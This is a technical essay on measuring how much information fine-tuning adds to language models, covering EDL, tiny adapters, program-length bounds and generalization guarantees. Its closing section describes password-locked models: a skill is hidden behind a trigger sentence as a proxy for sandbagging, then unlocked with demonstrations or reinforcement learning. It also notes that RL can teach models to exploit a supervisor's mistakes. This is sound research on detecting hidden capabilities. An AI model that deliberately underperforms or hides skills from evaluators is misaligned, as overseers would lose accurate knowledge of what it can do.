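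The condition can fail if the learning rate is so high that the loss swings up and down, or if training continues until the model memorizes its examples and does worse on new ones. Suppose the slow learner trains past its best point and its test loss climbs to 1.3 bits. The message still takes 110 bits, but the fresh labels now take 130, so EDL is −20. A clearly negative value is a sign that the training did damage.

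The proof by Donoway and colleagues that random labels give an EDL of zero depends on two assumptions. One is that training stops before the model becomes overconfident about new examples. A model that has memorized 1,000 coin tosses might assign 90% to heads or tails on each new toss without any basis. Its loss would then average 1.74 bits per new toss, and EDL would be about −740.

The proof also assumes that the base model's predictions already match the random distribution. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048, so every sequence carried exactly 704 bits. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits per sequence, because its predictions were suited to something more like ordinary text. A model that learned only to predict random tokens from this list would save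 364 bits on every new sequence. If learning this took the equivalent of ten sequences, EDL would be 3,640 bits. That result is correct, because the model has learned something true about the source, but a check with random labels therefore needs a base model that is already well calibrated for them.

EDL uses fresh labels, so it leaves out whatever the model has memorized about individual training examples. If the slow learner's final loss per label is 0.05 bits on its 100 training labels and 0.2 bits on new ones, it has memorized 15 bits that are specific to the training labels. Tan and colleagues measured this difference for three-digit addition, training the same small adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with demonstrations and with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 77% to around 94% under both methods. After a correction for adapters trained on other sums, training on demonstrations left about 193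 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and GRPO left about 57. Both amounts are small, a tenth of a bit per example or less, as one would expect for a task the model could mostly do already.

The same researchers planted secrets in a different training set, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user. Training on demonstrations stored 92% of the bits in these codes. GRPO stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly and so hardly ever got a reward. Eight-digit numbers were harder to learn from demonstrations. The adapter stored 4.5 of each number's 26.4 bits if the number appeared in the training set once, and 18.9 if it appeared four times. A test set without those users would not measure any of this learning, so EDL can be close to zero for a model that has just learned a particular password or recipe.

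### One example that settles the matter

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what EDL looks like when the base model has the skill and when it lacks it. In the simplest case of elicitation, a learner considers *m* rules equally likely and then sees one example that fits only one of them.

The French word with eight possible readings is such a case. If each reading predicts a different output for *chat*, Alice needs 3 bits to send *cat*, and Bob's uncertainty about the reading falls from 3 bits to zero.

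Donoway and colleagues say that these two numbers can differ. In their formal statement, an example contributes log₂ *k* bits to EDL, where *k* is the number of possible labels, and removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty about the rule, where *m* is the number of possible rules. But they also assume that exactly one rule fits the example and that the same number of rules produce each label. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many labels as rules, which makes the two quantities equal.

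Knowing the right reading helps the learner with every later word, but EDL includes only the 3 bits that Alice sent. If the learner makes no mistakes after *chat*, its EDL stays at 3 bits with 10, 100 or 10,000 examples, so EDL per example is inversely proportional to the size of the training set.

### A thousand facts to collect

For teaching, Donoway and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of cereal one must buy to get every card in a set. The learner has to meet *K* separate concepts, training examples pick among them at random, and each concept costs Δ extra bits until the learner has seen it once. After *n* examples,

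EDL = *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *u*)e⁻ᵘ], where *u* = *n*/*K*.

The thousand invented nouns with genders assigned by coin flip fit this model, with *K* = 1,000 and Δ = 1 bit. Each training example gives the gender of a noun picked at random from the list, and test examples are drawn the same way. The last column of the table gives EDL per example for the learner that only had to identify which of eight readings was correct.

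| Training examples | Nouns seen | EDL for the genders (bits) | Per example | Per example for the 3-bit choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 95 | 4.7 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 264 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 1,790 | 833 | 534 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 960 | 0.19 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

With enough data, the EDL for the genders approaches 1,000 bits, the information in the full list. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per noun, then falls because most new examples repeat what the learner knows. By Donoway and colleagues' formula, the learner has seen only 83% of the nouns at the peak, though they place it near full coverage. Seeing every noun takes about 7,500 examples on average.

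EDL rises slowly at first because a stored gender helps only when the same noun comes up again. After 100 examples the learner has stored the genders of 95 nouns, or 95 bits. But nine out of ten newly drawn nouns are not among them, so the stored genders save little on the test and EDL is only 4.7 bits. "Bits absorbed" is a slightly misleading name for EDL in small runs, because the learner may have stored much more than EDL measures.

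The same weighting makes rare skills count for little. If a rule saves 2 bits per question but applies to only one question in a hundred, learning it lowers the average test loss by 0.02 bits. A safety evaluator who cares mainly about those rare questions would do better to compute EDL on them alone. Both the training and test examples would have to be of that kind, because if they come from different sources, the formula mostly measures which set is harder.

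### Learning the format first

Most tasks require the right format as well as the right content. A model may have to write "The answer is" before each gender, which it can learn from one or two examples. Suppose that the format is worth 5 bits and that one example is enough to learn it. Adding these bits to those from the thousand genders gives an EDL per example of 0.51 bits after 10 examples, 0.10 after 100 and 0.27 after 1,000. EDL per example falls while the model has learned little except the format, and starts to rise only after about 100 examples.

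An evaluator who stopped at 100 examples would see a steady fall and could mistake this case of teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend computing the loss only on the answer's tokens, or showing the model the format beforehand with instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

The number of concepts matters for the same reason. A skill with ten components reaches its peak after about 18 examples, so an experiment whose smallest training set has 100 examples would miss the rise. The experiment needs some training sets with fewer examples than the skill has components, and the number of components usually isn't known in advance.

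### Results on language models

The toy models predict that EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation but rises before falling in teaching. *Bits That Count*, the theory's companion study, tested this on language models including Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

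In their preview of these results, Donoway and colleagues report that the two shapes appeared consistently across models and tasks. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. It dropped to nearly zero when the experimenters shuffled the labels at random, so it was not just measuring the amount of training. *Bits That Count* found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable level of performance.

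How EDL per example changes with dataset size is better evidence than total EDL. A low learning rate can turn an EDL of 3.6 bits into 180, but it should not make EDL per example rise with dataset size if the experimenter trains the model to its best test loss on every dataset. In elicitation, even a small dataset then brings the test loss down to its final level. EDL per example starts high, because the first pass takes many bits to encode, and falls as the dataset grows. In teaching, 100 examples cannot cover 1,000 concepts however often the model trains on them, so the test loss stays high, which keeps EDL per example low until more data are added.

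### How much an adapter can take in

The companion study also divided EDL by the number of trainable parameters. A LoRA adapter usually does about as well as full fine-tuning until it has too few parameters for the task. Donoway and colleagues report that performance drops off once EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching.

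The threshold for teaching makes sense as a limit on storage. Tan and colleagues measured how much random data LoRA adapters can memorize and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. An adapter that must store more than 1 useful bit per parameter is close to its capacity, particularly since ordinary training runs are much shorter than theirs.

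Limited storage cannot explain the threshold for elicitation. The smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues used on all layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 550,000 parameters and memorized about 1.4 million bits in its longest run. The elicitation threshold would limit it to somewhere between 5,500 and 55,000 bits, at most 4% of that amount. Donoway and colleagues attribute the gap to the different amounts of information that the two kinds of learning require, but they leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open. The ratio may be low in elicitation simply because there is so little to absorb. It would then describe the task more than the adapter, and an evaluator could not treat it as a measure of the adapter's capacity.

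An adapter's capacity also depends on where it is placed in the model. Among adapters of nearly equal size on the small model, Tan and colleagues found 3.06 bits per parameter on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 2.27 against 0.53. An adapter confined to attention layers could fill up before reaching 1 bit per parameter, so a threshold measured with one kind of adapter may not apply to another.

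### Teaching a prerequisite first

Comparing different tasks leaves room for doubt, because a task that needs few bits may just be easier. The companion study therefore also changed what the model knew while keeping the task the same. For a task that showed the signs of teaching, the experimenters first trained the model on a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with an operator. The task then showed the signs of elicitation. Donoway and colleagues report that the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and that EDL per example no longer rose before it fell.

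The invented nouns show why this should happen. Suppose the task is to put *le* or *la* in front of each of the thousand nouns. A base model that has never seen them needs 1,000 bits. A model that has already learned to label each noun masculine or feminine lacks only the rule connecting the labels to the articles, which is 1 bit if both pairings seem equally likely. It received the other 1,000 bits in earlier training, and EDL counts only what the model takes in after the experimenter's chosen starting point.

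This is the strongest evidence in the study that EDL responds to prior knowledge. In one case the experimenters taught the model the skill themselves, so they know it is present without having to infer it from the bits. It is less clear how far the result applies to skills a model learned in pretraining, which may be less tidy than multiplication taught in a single notation.

### Counting the whole program

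In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) used Alice's scheme differently. They looked for the shortest program that, given access to a model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. Some of their programs contain training examples compressed with the current model, and these programs decode the examples and train on them batch by batch, as Bob does. Others contain a compressed prompt or the weights of an adapter. The program's length includes everything except standard software libraries, and they subtract nothing for unpredictable wording, so the length is an upper limit on the information needed.

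Some of these limits are only a few thousand bits. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No base model in the study had scored above 29.6% without help. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A French vocabulary doesn't fit in 500 bytes, so it must already have been in the model. The shortest programs generally contained prompts, and training on examples worked better only at greater lengths.

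Higher scores required far more bits. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best result on GSM8K (67.6%) and 25 million on an instruction-following test. After the developers' post-training, the model gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. This looks like a larger version of the effect of teaching a prerequisite. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training had included the training data for both benchmarks. The developers may simply have supplied the missing bits for these two tasks.

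The largest figures also show how loose an upper limit can be. For SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, the GSM8K score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a full copy of the weights at 16 bits each. The whole training set was about 30 million bits, and Bob can rebuild the fine-tuned weights from it, so the model should in principle have a description more than a thousand times shorter.

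### Prediction, understanding and rewards

A program that works is direct evidence of a skill, because someone has run it and scored the answers. EDL is less direct, since it measures how well the model predicts the labels. Donoway and colleagues stress that it does not measure understanding. A model might lower its loss by learning the chemistry or by learning that the longest multiple-choice answer is usually right, and EDL would count both the same. EDL is also close to zero both for a model that showed the skill fully before training and for one that learned nothing, so test scores are needed to distinguish these two cases.

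EDL does not yet have a version for reinforcement learning. Donoway and colleagues restrict their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, and their method doesn't carry over easily. With demonstrations, Alice has labels that the model is learning to predict. In RLVR, she could send only the scores. Adding up the bits needed to send them gives the bits supplied, but subtracting the bits needed to send fresh scores would not give the bits absorbed. If the model's pass rate rises from 10% to 50%, a score takes an average of 0.47 bits to send at the beginning and 1 bit at the end, so the difference would be negative even though the model had become five times as likely to succeed.

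## How small a change to the weights is enough

Nobody can yet compute EDL for reinforcement learning, but we can measure the size of the file that turns a base model into the trained one, whatever kind of training produced it. This file is usually far larger than necessary because it has room for changes to millions or billions of weights. Several research groups have therefore restricted training to a tiny change and measured how much of the improvement remains. If a few bytes are enough, they cannot contain the skill, so the base model must supply the rest.

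### What a short file cannot contain

A file of 208 bits, or 26 bytes, can take 2²⁰⁸ different forms. If the base model and the program that reads the file are fixed before training, each form corresponds to one trained model, so training picks one model from a predetermined list.

Picking the best answer sheet from a list can beat guessing, even if the list was written without any knowledge of the answers. For the thousand invented nouns, whose genders were assigned by coin flip, the best sheet in a well-designed list of 2²⁰⁸ will typically have about 76% of the genders right. With a million nouns, the best sheet would have less than 51% right, because the same 208 bits have to cover a thousand times as many coin flips.

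A short file is therefore strong evidence only when the skill covers far more independent questions than the file has bits. School mathematics meets this condition because the number of possible word problems is practically unlimited.

A change to the weights that fits in a tiny file can't hold a large body of new facts, but it could still teach a base model a new short rule if the model has the means to apply it. For example, French nouns ending in *-tion* are nearly all feminine. This rule settles the gender of a great many words, yet it takes very few bits to convey to someone who can already read French.

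### Adapters of rank 1

LoRA leaves each weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

Here α is a constant, and the rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. At rank 1, the adapter measures how strongly the layer's input matches one pattern and adds a proportional amount of a second pattern to the output. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192.

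Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate in each case. The supervised runs made one pass over Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning throughout. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, which Thinking Machines attributes to a lack of capacity. *Bits That Count* uses EDL to predict when an adapter will fall behind.

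In reinforcement learning, the adapter's rank made no visible difference. The experimenters trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, which is larger and harder than both. Training progressed almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full fine-tuning, and with either method the model began to backtrack and check its own work.

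These results support the estimate of about one bit per episode, but they provide little evidence about elicitation. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter's 3 million parameters can store nearly 20 times as many bits as the scores in the MATH run could supply. An adapter with that much spare capacity should match full fine-tuning whether the rewards elicited a skill or taught one.

*Structure Over Scale* reports that under GRPO with moderate batch sizes, raising an adapter's rank past a threshold can suddenly and permanently ruin the model. The failure of a larger adapter therefore doesn't show that there was little to learn. A low rank may work best because training is more stable at that rank.

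### Thirteen parameters

To learn anything about elicitation, one needs an adapter with less room than the training signal could fill. Morris and colleagues built one, called TinyLoRA. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of patterns, one in the layer's input and one in its output, with a strength for each pair. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest few pairs (two in the main experiments) and trains only a way of recombining them:

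*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*V* contains the input patterns, *U* the output patterns and Σ the strengths. The *P*s are small random matrices that stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ. Different weight matrices can share the same numbers, so training may change only 13 numbers across the whole model, or even one. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers make the 26-byte file.

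Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Three passes with four answers per problem produced 90,000 scores, which could supply about 28,000 bits under the tighter limit for problems with one right answer. An adapter with 13 parameters has room for less than 1% of that, yet it raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95%, and a single parameter added about 4 points.

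The size of these gains depends on a doubtful starting score. The paper's text gives 76% for the untrained model, but its table of results on several benchmarks gives 88.2%, and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. The 13-parameter adapter in that table, which Morris and colleagues trained on MATH problems, gains only 3.6 points on GSM8K when measured from 88.2%. The table's baselines come from an earlier study, so the two teams may have used different prompts or checked answers differently. Alternatively, the text may give the smaller model's score by mistake. If both figures are right, changing the test procedure shifts the score by 12 points, nearly as much as the training does.

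The harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. This table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on MATH.

| Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits each | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

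On average, 13 parameters recovered 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%. The first and last rows again come from the earlier study, so the same doubt applies to this comparison. AIME also has only 30 problems, and the model with the 13-parameter adapter solved about four more of them than the untrained model. The gain on MATH500 is more reliable, at 50 more problems solved out of 500.

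Morris and colleagues suggest that a small update is enough because the model already contains the knowledge it needs and only its style has to change. Writing longer answers may be enough, which others have found to help greatly in mathematics. In the MATH runs, models with larger adapters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer answers. An instruction to keep working would easily fit in 26 bytes. A direct test would be to prompt the untrained model for longer answers and measure how much of the gain appears.

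### Why demonstrations did worse in the same space

When Morris and colleagues trained the same adapters on demonstrations, accuracy reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. This supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. They hypothesize that fitting the wording of the demonstrations took up the small adapters' limited capacity.

Supervised fine-tuning scored lower even though a file of the same size could hold a good solution. Both methods had the same 2²⁰⁸ possible adapters, including the one that scored 91%. Supervised fine-tuning optimized for predicting the text of the demonstrations, and the resulting adapter was worse at finding answers.

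The demonstrations also came from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's own outputs might give different results. The on-policy distillation by Zhu and colleagues suggests that it does. Their student model wrote its own answers and had an adapter of only 3,984 parameters, and the method beat direct training on rewards. A small adapter can evidently learn well from token-by-token training if it does not also have to learn someone else's wording.

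### Random parameters and larger models

TinyLoRA uses the base model's structure to help choose its few directions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained randomly chosen parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Ten thousand parameters at 16 bits each take up 20 kilobytes.

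The experimenter draws the 100 parameters at random before training, so the choice adds no information about the task, and only the 1,600 bits for their values need to be counted. Specifying the best 100 parameters out of eight billion would take about 2,800 bits, more than the values themselves.

Recovering the last part of the gap takes disproportionately many parameters. This is consistent with a model that first identifies the task and the answer format, which takes few bits, and then makes many smaller corrections. Across tasks, model sizes and model families, a logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The study offers this relationship as a possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. That would also require the curve for a task that the base model certainly cannot do, to see whether it looks different.

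If the base model supplies most of the skill, the same small change should do more for a better base model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tested this with 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on them recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. A rank-1 adapter also produced substantial gains in this model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became better at predicting the text of such solutions, as measured by held-out loss, but their ability to solve problems improved little or got worse.

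Morris and colleagues found the same pattern within the Qwen family. By the averages in their table, 16 parameters recovered 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning in the 3B model, while 13 parameters recovered 66% in the 7B model. Larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. Size is only a rough proxy for prior skill, since a larger model may also learn new material faster, but the 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, which leaves very little space for new material.

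### Before and after post-training

"Instruct" in a Qwen model's name means that its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The 26 bytes therefore cover only the change made after that training, and the total change from the pretrained model could be much larger.

The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured make it possible to compare the two. Formally, they are estimates of a task's *complexity*:

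*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the smallest length of a program that scores at least δ on task *T* with access to the weights θ

One can also define this length for a program without access to the weights, and the difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Nobody knows how to estimate the second length, because that would mean finding a short program that solves school mathematics without a language model. Finding the shortest program is also impossible in general. The experiments therefore give upper limits on how much information must be added to a model, but they don't measure how much it already contains.

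These limits include the Python code that runs the program, which makes the most striking results look larger than they are. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. If that program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, its code took 3,704 bits and its compressed prompt took about 650 bits, or 82 bytes. On the same assumption, the prompt that improved Olmo3-7B's translations took 36 bytes. These figures are close to the size of the TinyLoRA file, even though Olmo3-32B had not yet gone through post-training.

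As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same search on Olmo3-7B with random weights, using prompts, training examples and adapters. The best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. Nearly all of the skill disappears without the pretrained weights, which is the most direct evidence that the programs' bits do not contain it.

Before post-training, programs had to be hundreds of kilobytes to gigabytes long to reach the highest scores, but afterwards about a kilobyte was enough. Post-training also raised the highest scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on the instruction-following test.

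Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use. But if the upper limits of megabytes before post-training are anywhere near the truth, post-training supplied far more than a choice of format, at least on tests whose training data it had included. A short file for an instruction-tuned model shows that the model had the skill before the last step of training, but doesn't show which earlier step supplied it.

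Some TinyLoRA results also show that exposure to a subject does not by itself ensure that a very small change to the weights will elicit a skill. Training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialized in mathematics, compared with 87% for the general Instruct model. Training 392 parameters raised the Math model's share to 70%.

### From a short file to a guarantee

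Counting the possible models also gives a mathematical guarantee about how much luck can raise a model's score. If we fix a model in advance and test it on *m* random problems, with *m* large, its score will rarely be much higher than its true accuracy. But training picks the model after seeing the problems, and a few of the 2ᶜ candidates that a file of *c* bits can describe will score well by luck. A shorter file allows fewer candidates, so luck can explain less of a high score.

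Zhu and colleagues turned this into a bound for RLVR. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√*n*) × √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*]

Here *C* is the length of the file in bits, *m* is the number of training problems, and *n* is the number of answers sampled for each problem to measure accuracy. The factor with *n* accounts for randomness in the model's answers.

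The bound is useful only if *C* is small compared with *m*. Bridgewater AIA Labs' plain-language account, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), gives a budget of a few kilobytes for the change to the weights, assuming 500,000 problems and a penalty of about 10 percentage points. Even a rank-1 adapter for the model the lab used is more than 500 times that size.

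To meet the budget, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with RLVR, using a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B. They distilled it into a TinyLoRA student with 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, then rounded every number to one of five values. The files were all under a kilobyte: 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for writing SQL database queries. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Rounding to only two values ruined the models, while using many more than five lengthened the file faster than it improved accuracy.

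For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and 64 answers to each, the formula gives a penalty of about 8.6 points. The experimenters measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems to save computing time, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 11 points below the measured accuracy. Across the four domains, this gap was 6 to 11 points, and the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's score.

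Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the base model new capabilities that generalize. The theorem supports the claim that they generalize, because a model that had merely memorized its training problems could not have scored so high with such a short file. It does not establish whether the capabilities were new, and the length of the files suggests that the base model already had most of what they required. A file of fewer than 8,000 bits cannot teach a model SQL from scratch. The largest gain was on SQL, where the base model scored only about 4%. That low score may reflect the checker's requirements as much as a lack of SQL knowledge, because the checker accepted a query only inside particular tags, at the end of a procedure with up to five turns.

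Tests across domains support the same conclusion. On general-knowledge questions, which include medicine and law, the student trained only on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy 25.9 points above the base model's score. Its 7,726 bits came from that training, so they are very unlikely to include medical or legal facts. However, the checkers in both domains looked for the final answer in a box, so learning to put it there would raise scores in both.

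Finding a short file can also take a lot of computing power. The teacher's run took 200 steps with 512 answers each, or 102,400 answers in all, and distillation used another 102,400. The theorem applies only to the final file and places no limit on this search. Anyone with the file can unlock the skill at once, but an attacker without it may have to repeat much of the search. The file's length is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power an attacker would need.

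### Bits outside the file

The program that reads the file also contains information. Zhu and colleagues list what their program takes as given, including where the adapters go, the patterns from the singular value decomposition, the random matrices and the maximum answer length. The patterns come from the base model's weights, so the base model supplies them. The random matrices come from a random number generator with a fixed seed and contain nothing about mathematics.

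Information about the task can still enter this part if the experimenter tries many versions and keeps the best. Zhu and colleagues tried ten numbers of rounding levels, so they added 4 bits to every file to record the choice. Morris and colleagues compared several numbers of patterns and several ways of sharing parameters, but did not count those choices in their 26 bytes (208 bits). Choosing the best of 1,000 such designs would add about 10 bits, and choosing the best of 1,000 random seeds for the matrices would add another 10. Those 20 bits would be a small correction to 208 bits, but they would more than double the 16 bits of the single-parameter adapter.

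Searching over the seven learning rates does not lengthen the file, because every rate produces one of the same 2²⁰⁸ adapters. But choosing the rate by its score on the test problems can make the reported accuracy slightly too high.

A more serious worry is what the base model was trained on. Qwen's developers added pretraining data to improve its mathematics, which is why Thinking Machines used Llama for its GSM8K and MATH runs. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that Qwen may have been trained on similar problems. If so, the base model would still supply nearly everything, but part of that might be memorized solutions instead of a general skill at solving problems.

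Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five parameters, Llama barely improved. With 100, the 3B Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K and the 3B Qwen model reached 74%. With 500, or one kilobyte, Llama reached 85%. Morris and colleagues note that differences in architecture could also play a part. A kilobyte is still far too little to hold the English, arithmetic and everyday knowledge that word problems require, so the Llama results also support elicitation, though the 26-byte figure depends on using Qwen.

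## Password-locked models: a test with a known hidden skill

Outsiders cannot check exactly what Qwen or Llama models knew before the experiments with tiny adapters, so they have to infer elicitation from the small size of the change. They don't need this inference for a *password-locked model*, which its makers train to solve problems well if the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can measure the hidden skill. If training without the password then raises the score to the same level, it has elicited the skill, and the amount of data used shows how many bits elicitation can take.

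Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Their models are small and old by current standards, but later studies have repeated the test on larger ones.

### Building the lock

The experimenters first fine-tuned a capable base model to do a task as well as possible. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate this strong model's answers. The resulting weak model made a real attempt at each problem but usually failed. Finally, they trained the original base model to give the strong model's answers when a problem included the password and the weak model's answers when it didn't.

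The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In four fifths of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a list of chess moves, so the model had to learn to respond to one particular sentence.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Demonstrations used for unlocking |
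|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Solutions by GPT-4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Solutions by GPT-4 |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Critiques by GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The experimenters used 40% of each set for locking, a different 30% for unlocking and another 20% for testing, so a model could not pass the test by remembering solutions from either kind of training.

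### One solution or several hundred labels

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Training on a single demonstration repeated it between 256 and 1,024 times, but the repetition supplies no additional bits. The experimenters chose the best of three training lengths by test score, which adds at most 1.6 bits but may slightly inflate the results.

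Eliciting the hidden skill on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. In the talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (2025), Fabien Roger, one of the paper's lead authors, attributes this to how little information each multiple-choice answer contains. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a long answer is harder to memorize.

With good demonstrations, the model came close to its password-unlocked score on programs, mathematics and MMLU, but stayed well below it on critiques. The strong model for the critique task had imitated the reference critiques and then gone through reinforcement learning, and its critiques had become better than the reference ones. The gap closed when the experimenters used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations.

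Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked skills in others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 examples from a single part of MATH or MMLU and tested on the rest. On MATH, this usually worked as well as training on all the subjects, while on MMLU the result depended on the subject. Training on one subject often unlocked others even when each had its own password. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on mathematics raised the mathematics score to about 30%, and training on programming raised it to about 28%, according to Roger's figures. C++ programs contain few of the methods needed for competition geometry, so most of the skill behind that 28% must already have been in the model.

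### Unlocking with scores alone

An auditor may recognize a correct answer without being able to write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several methods, including *expert iteration*. In each round, the locked model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, a check graded the answers, and the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the best 64. They ran 50 rounds, which produced 32,000 graded answers.

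With a pass/fail check, how well this works depends on how many of the 640 answers pass. If 10% or more pass, all 64 selected answers can be correct. If 1% pass, only about six of the 64 are correct, and the other 58 are wrong answers chosen at random. That is still ten times the share of correct answers in the model's own output, so the pass rate can rise from round to round. If one answer in 10,000 passes, the whole run yields about three correct answers, each selected alongside 63 wrong ones.

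Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and critiques. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves a MATH problem. It also failed on models trained to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution regardless of the problem. A few demonstrations had unlocked the same mathematical skill, so the model still had it, but training on scores could not bring it out when the model almost never showed it.

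Greenblatt and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning was faster when they first fine-tuned the model on a few mediocre solutions from Pythia-7B. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports a similar result for competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with weaker models as the supervisors. Demonstrations by a much weaker model broke the habit of underperforming but did not restore full performance. Reinforcement learning then recovered the rest. Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Higher pass rates may explain part of the benefit, because the scores begin to carry information once the model sometimes makes a proper attempt.

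### Converting the data to bits

Greenblatt and colleagues count examples and answers, which we can convert to bits. A label on a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, a pass/fail score at most 1, and a written solution about 1 bit per token. The table also includes the study's iterated direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that compares two answers to a problem and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

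| Training signal | Amount | Bits supplied |
|---|---:|---:|
| One written solution | 500 tokens | about 500 |
| Multiple-choice labels | 512 | at most 1,024 |
| Scores for iterated DPO | 26,400 | at most 26,400 |
| Scores for expert iteration | 32,000 | at most 32,000 |

The scores for expert iteration would have carried about 15,000 bits if the pass rate had been 10% throughout, and 47 bits if it had been 0.01%.

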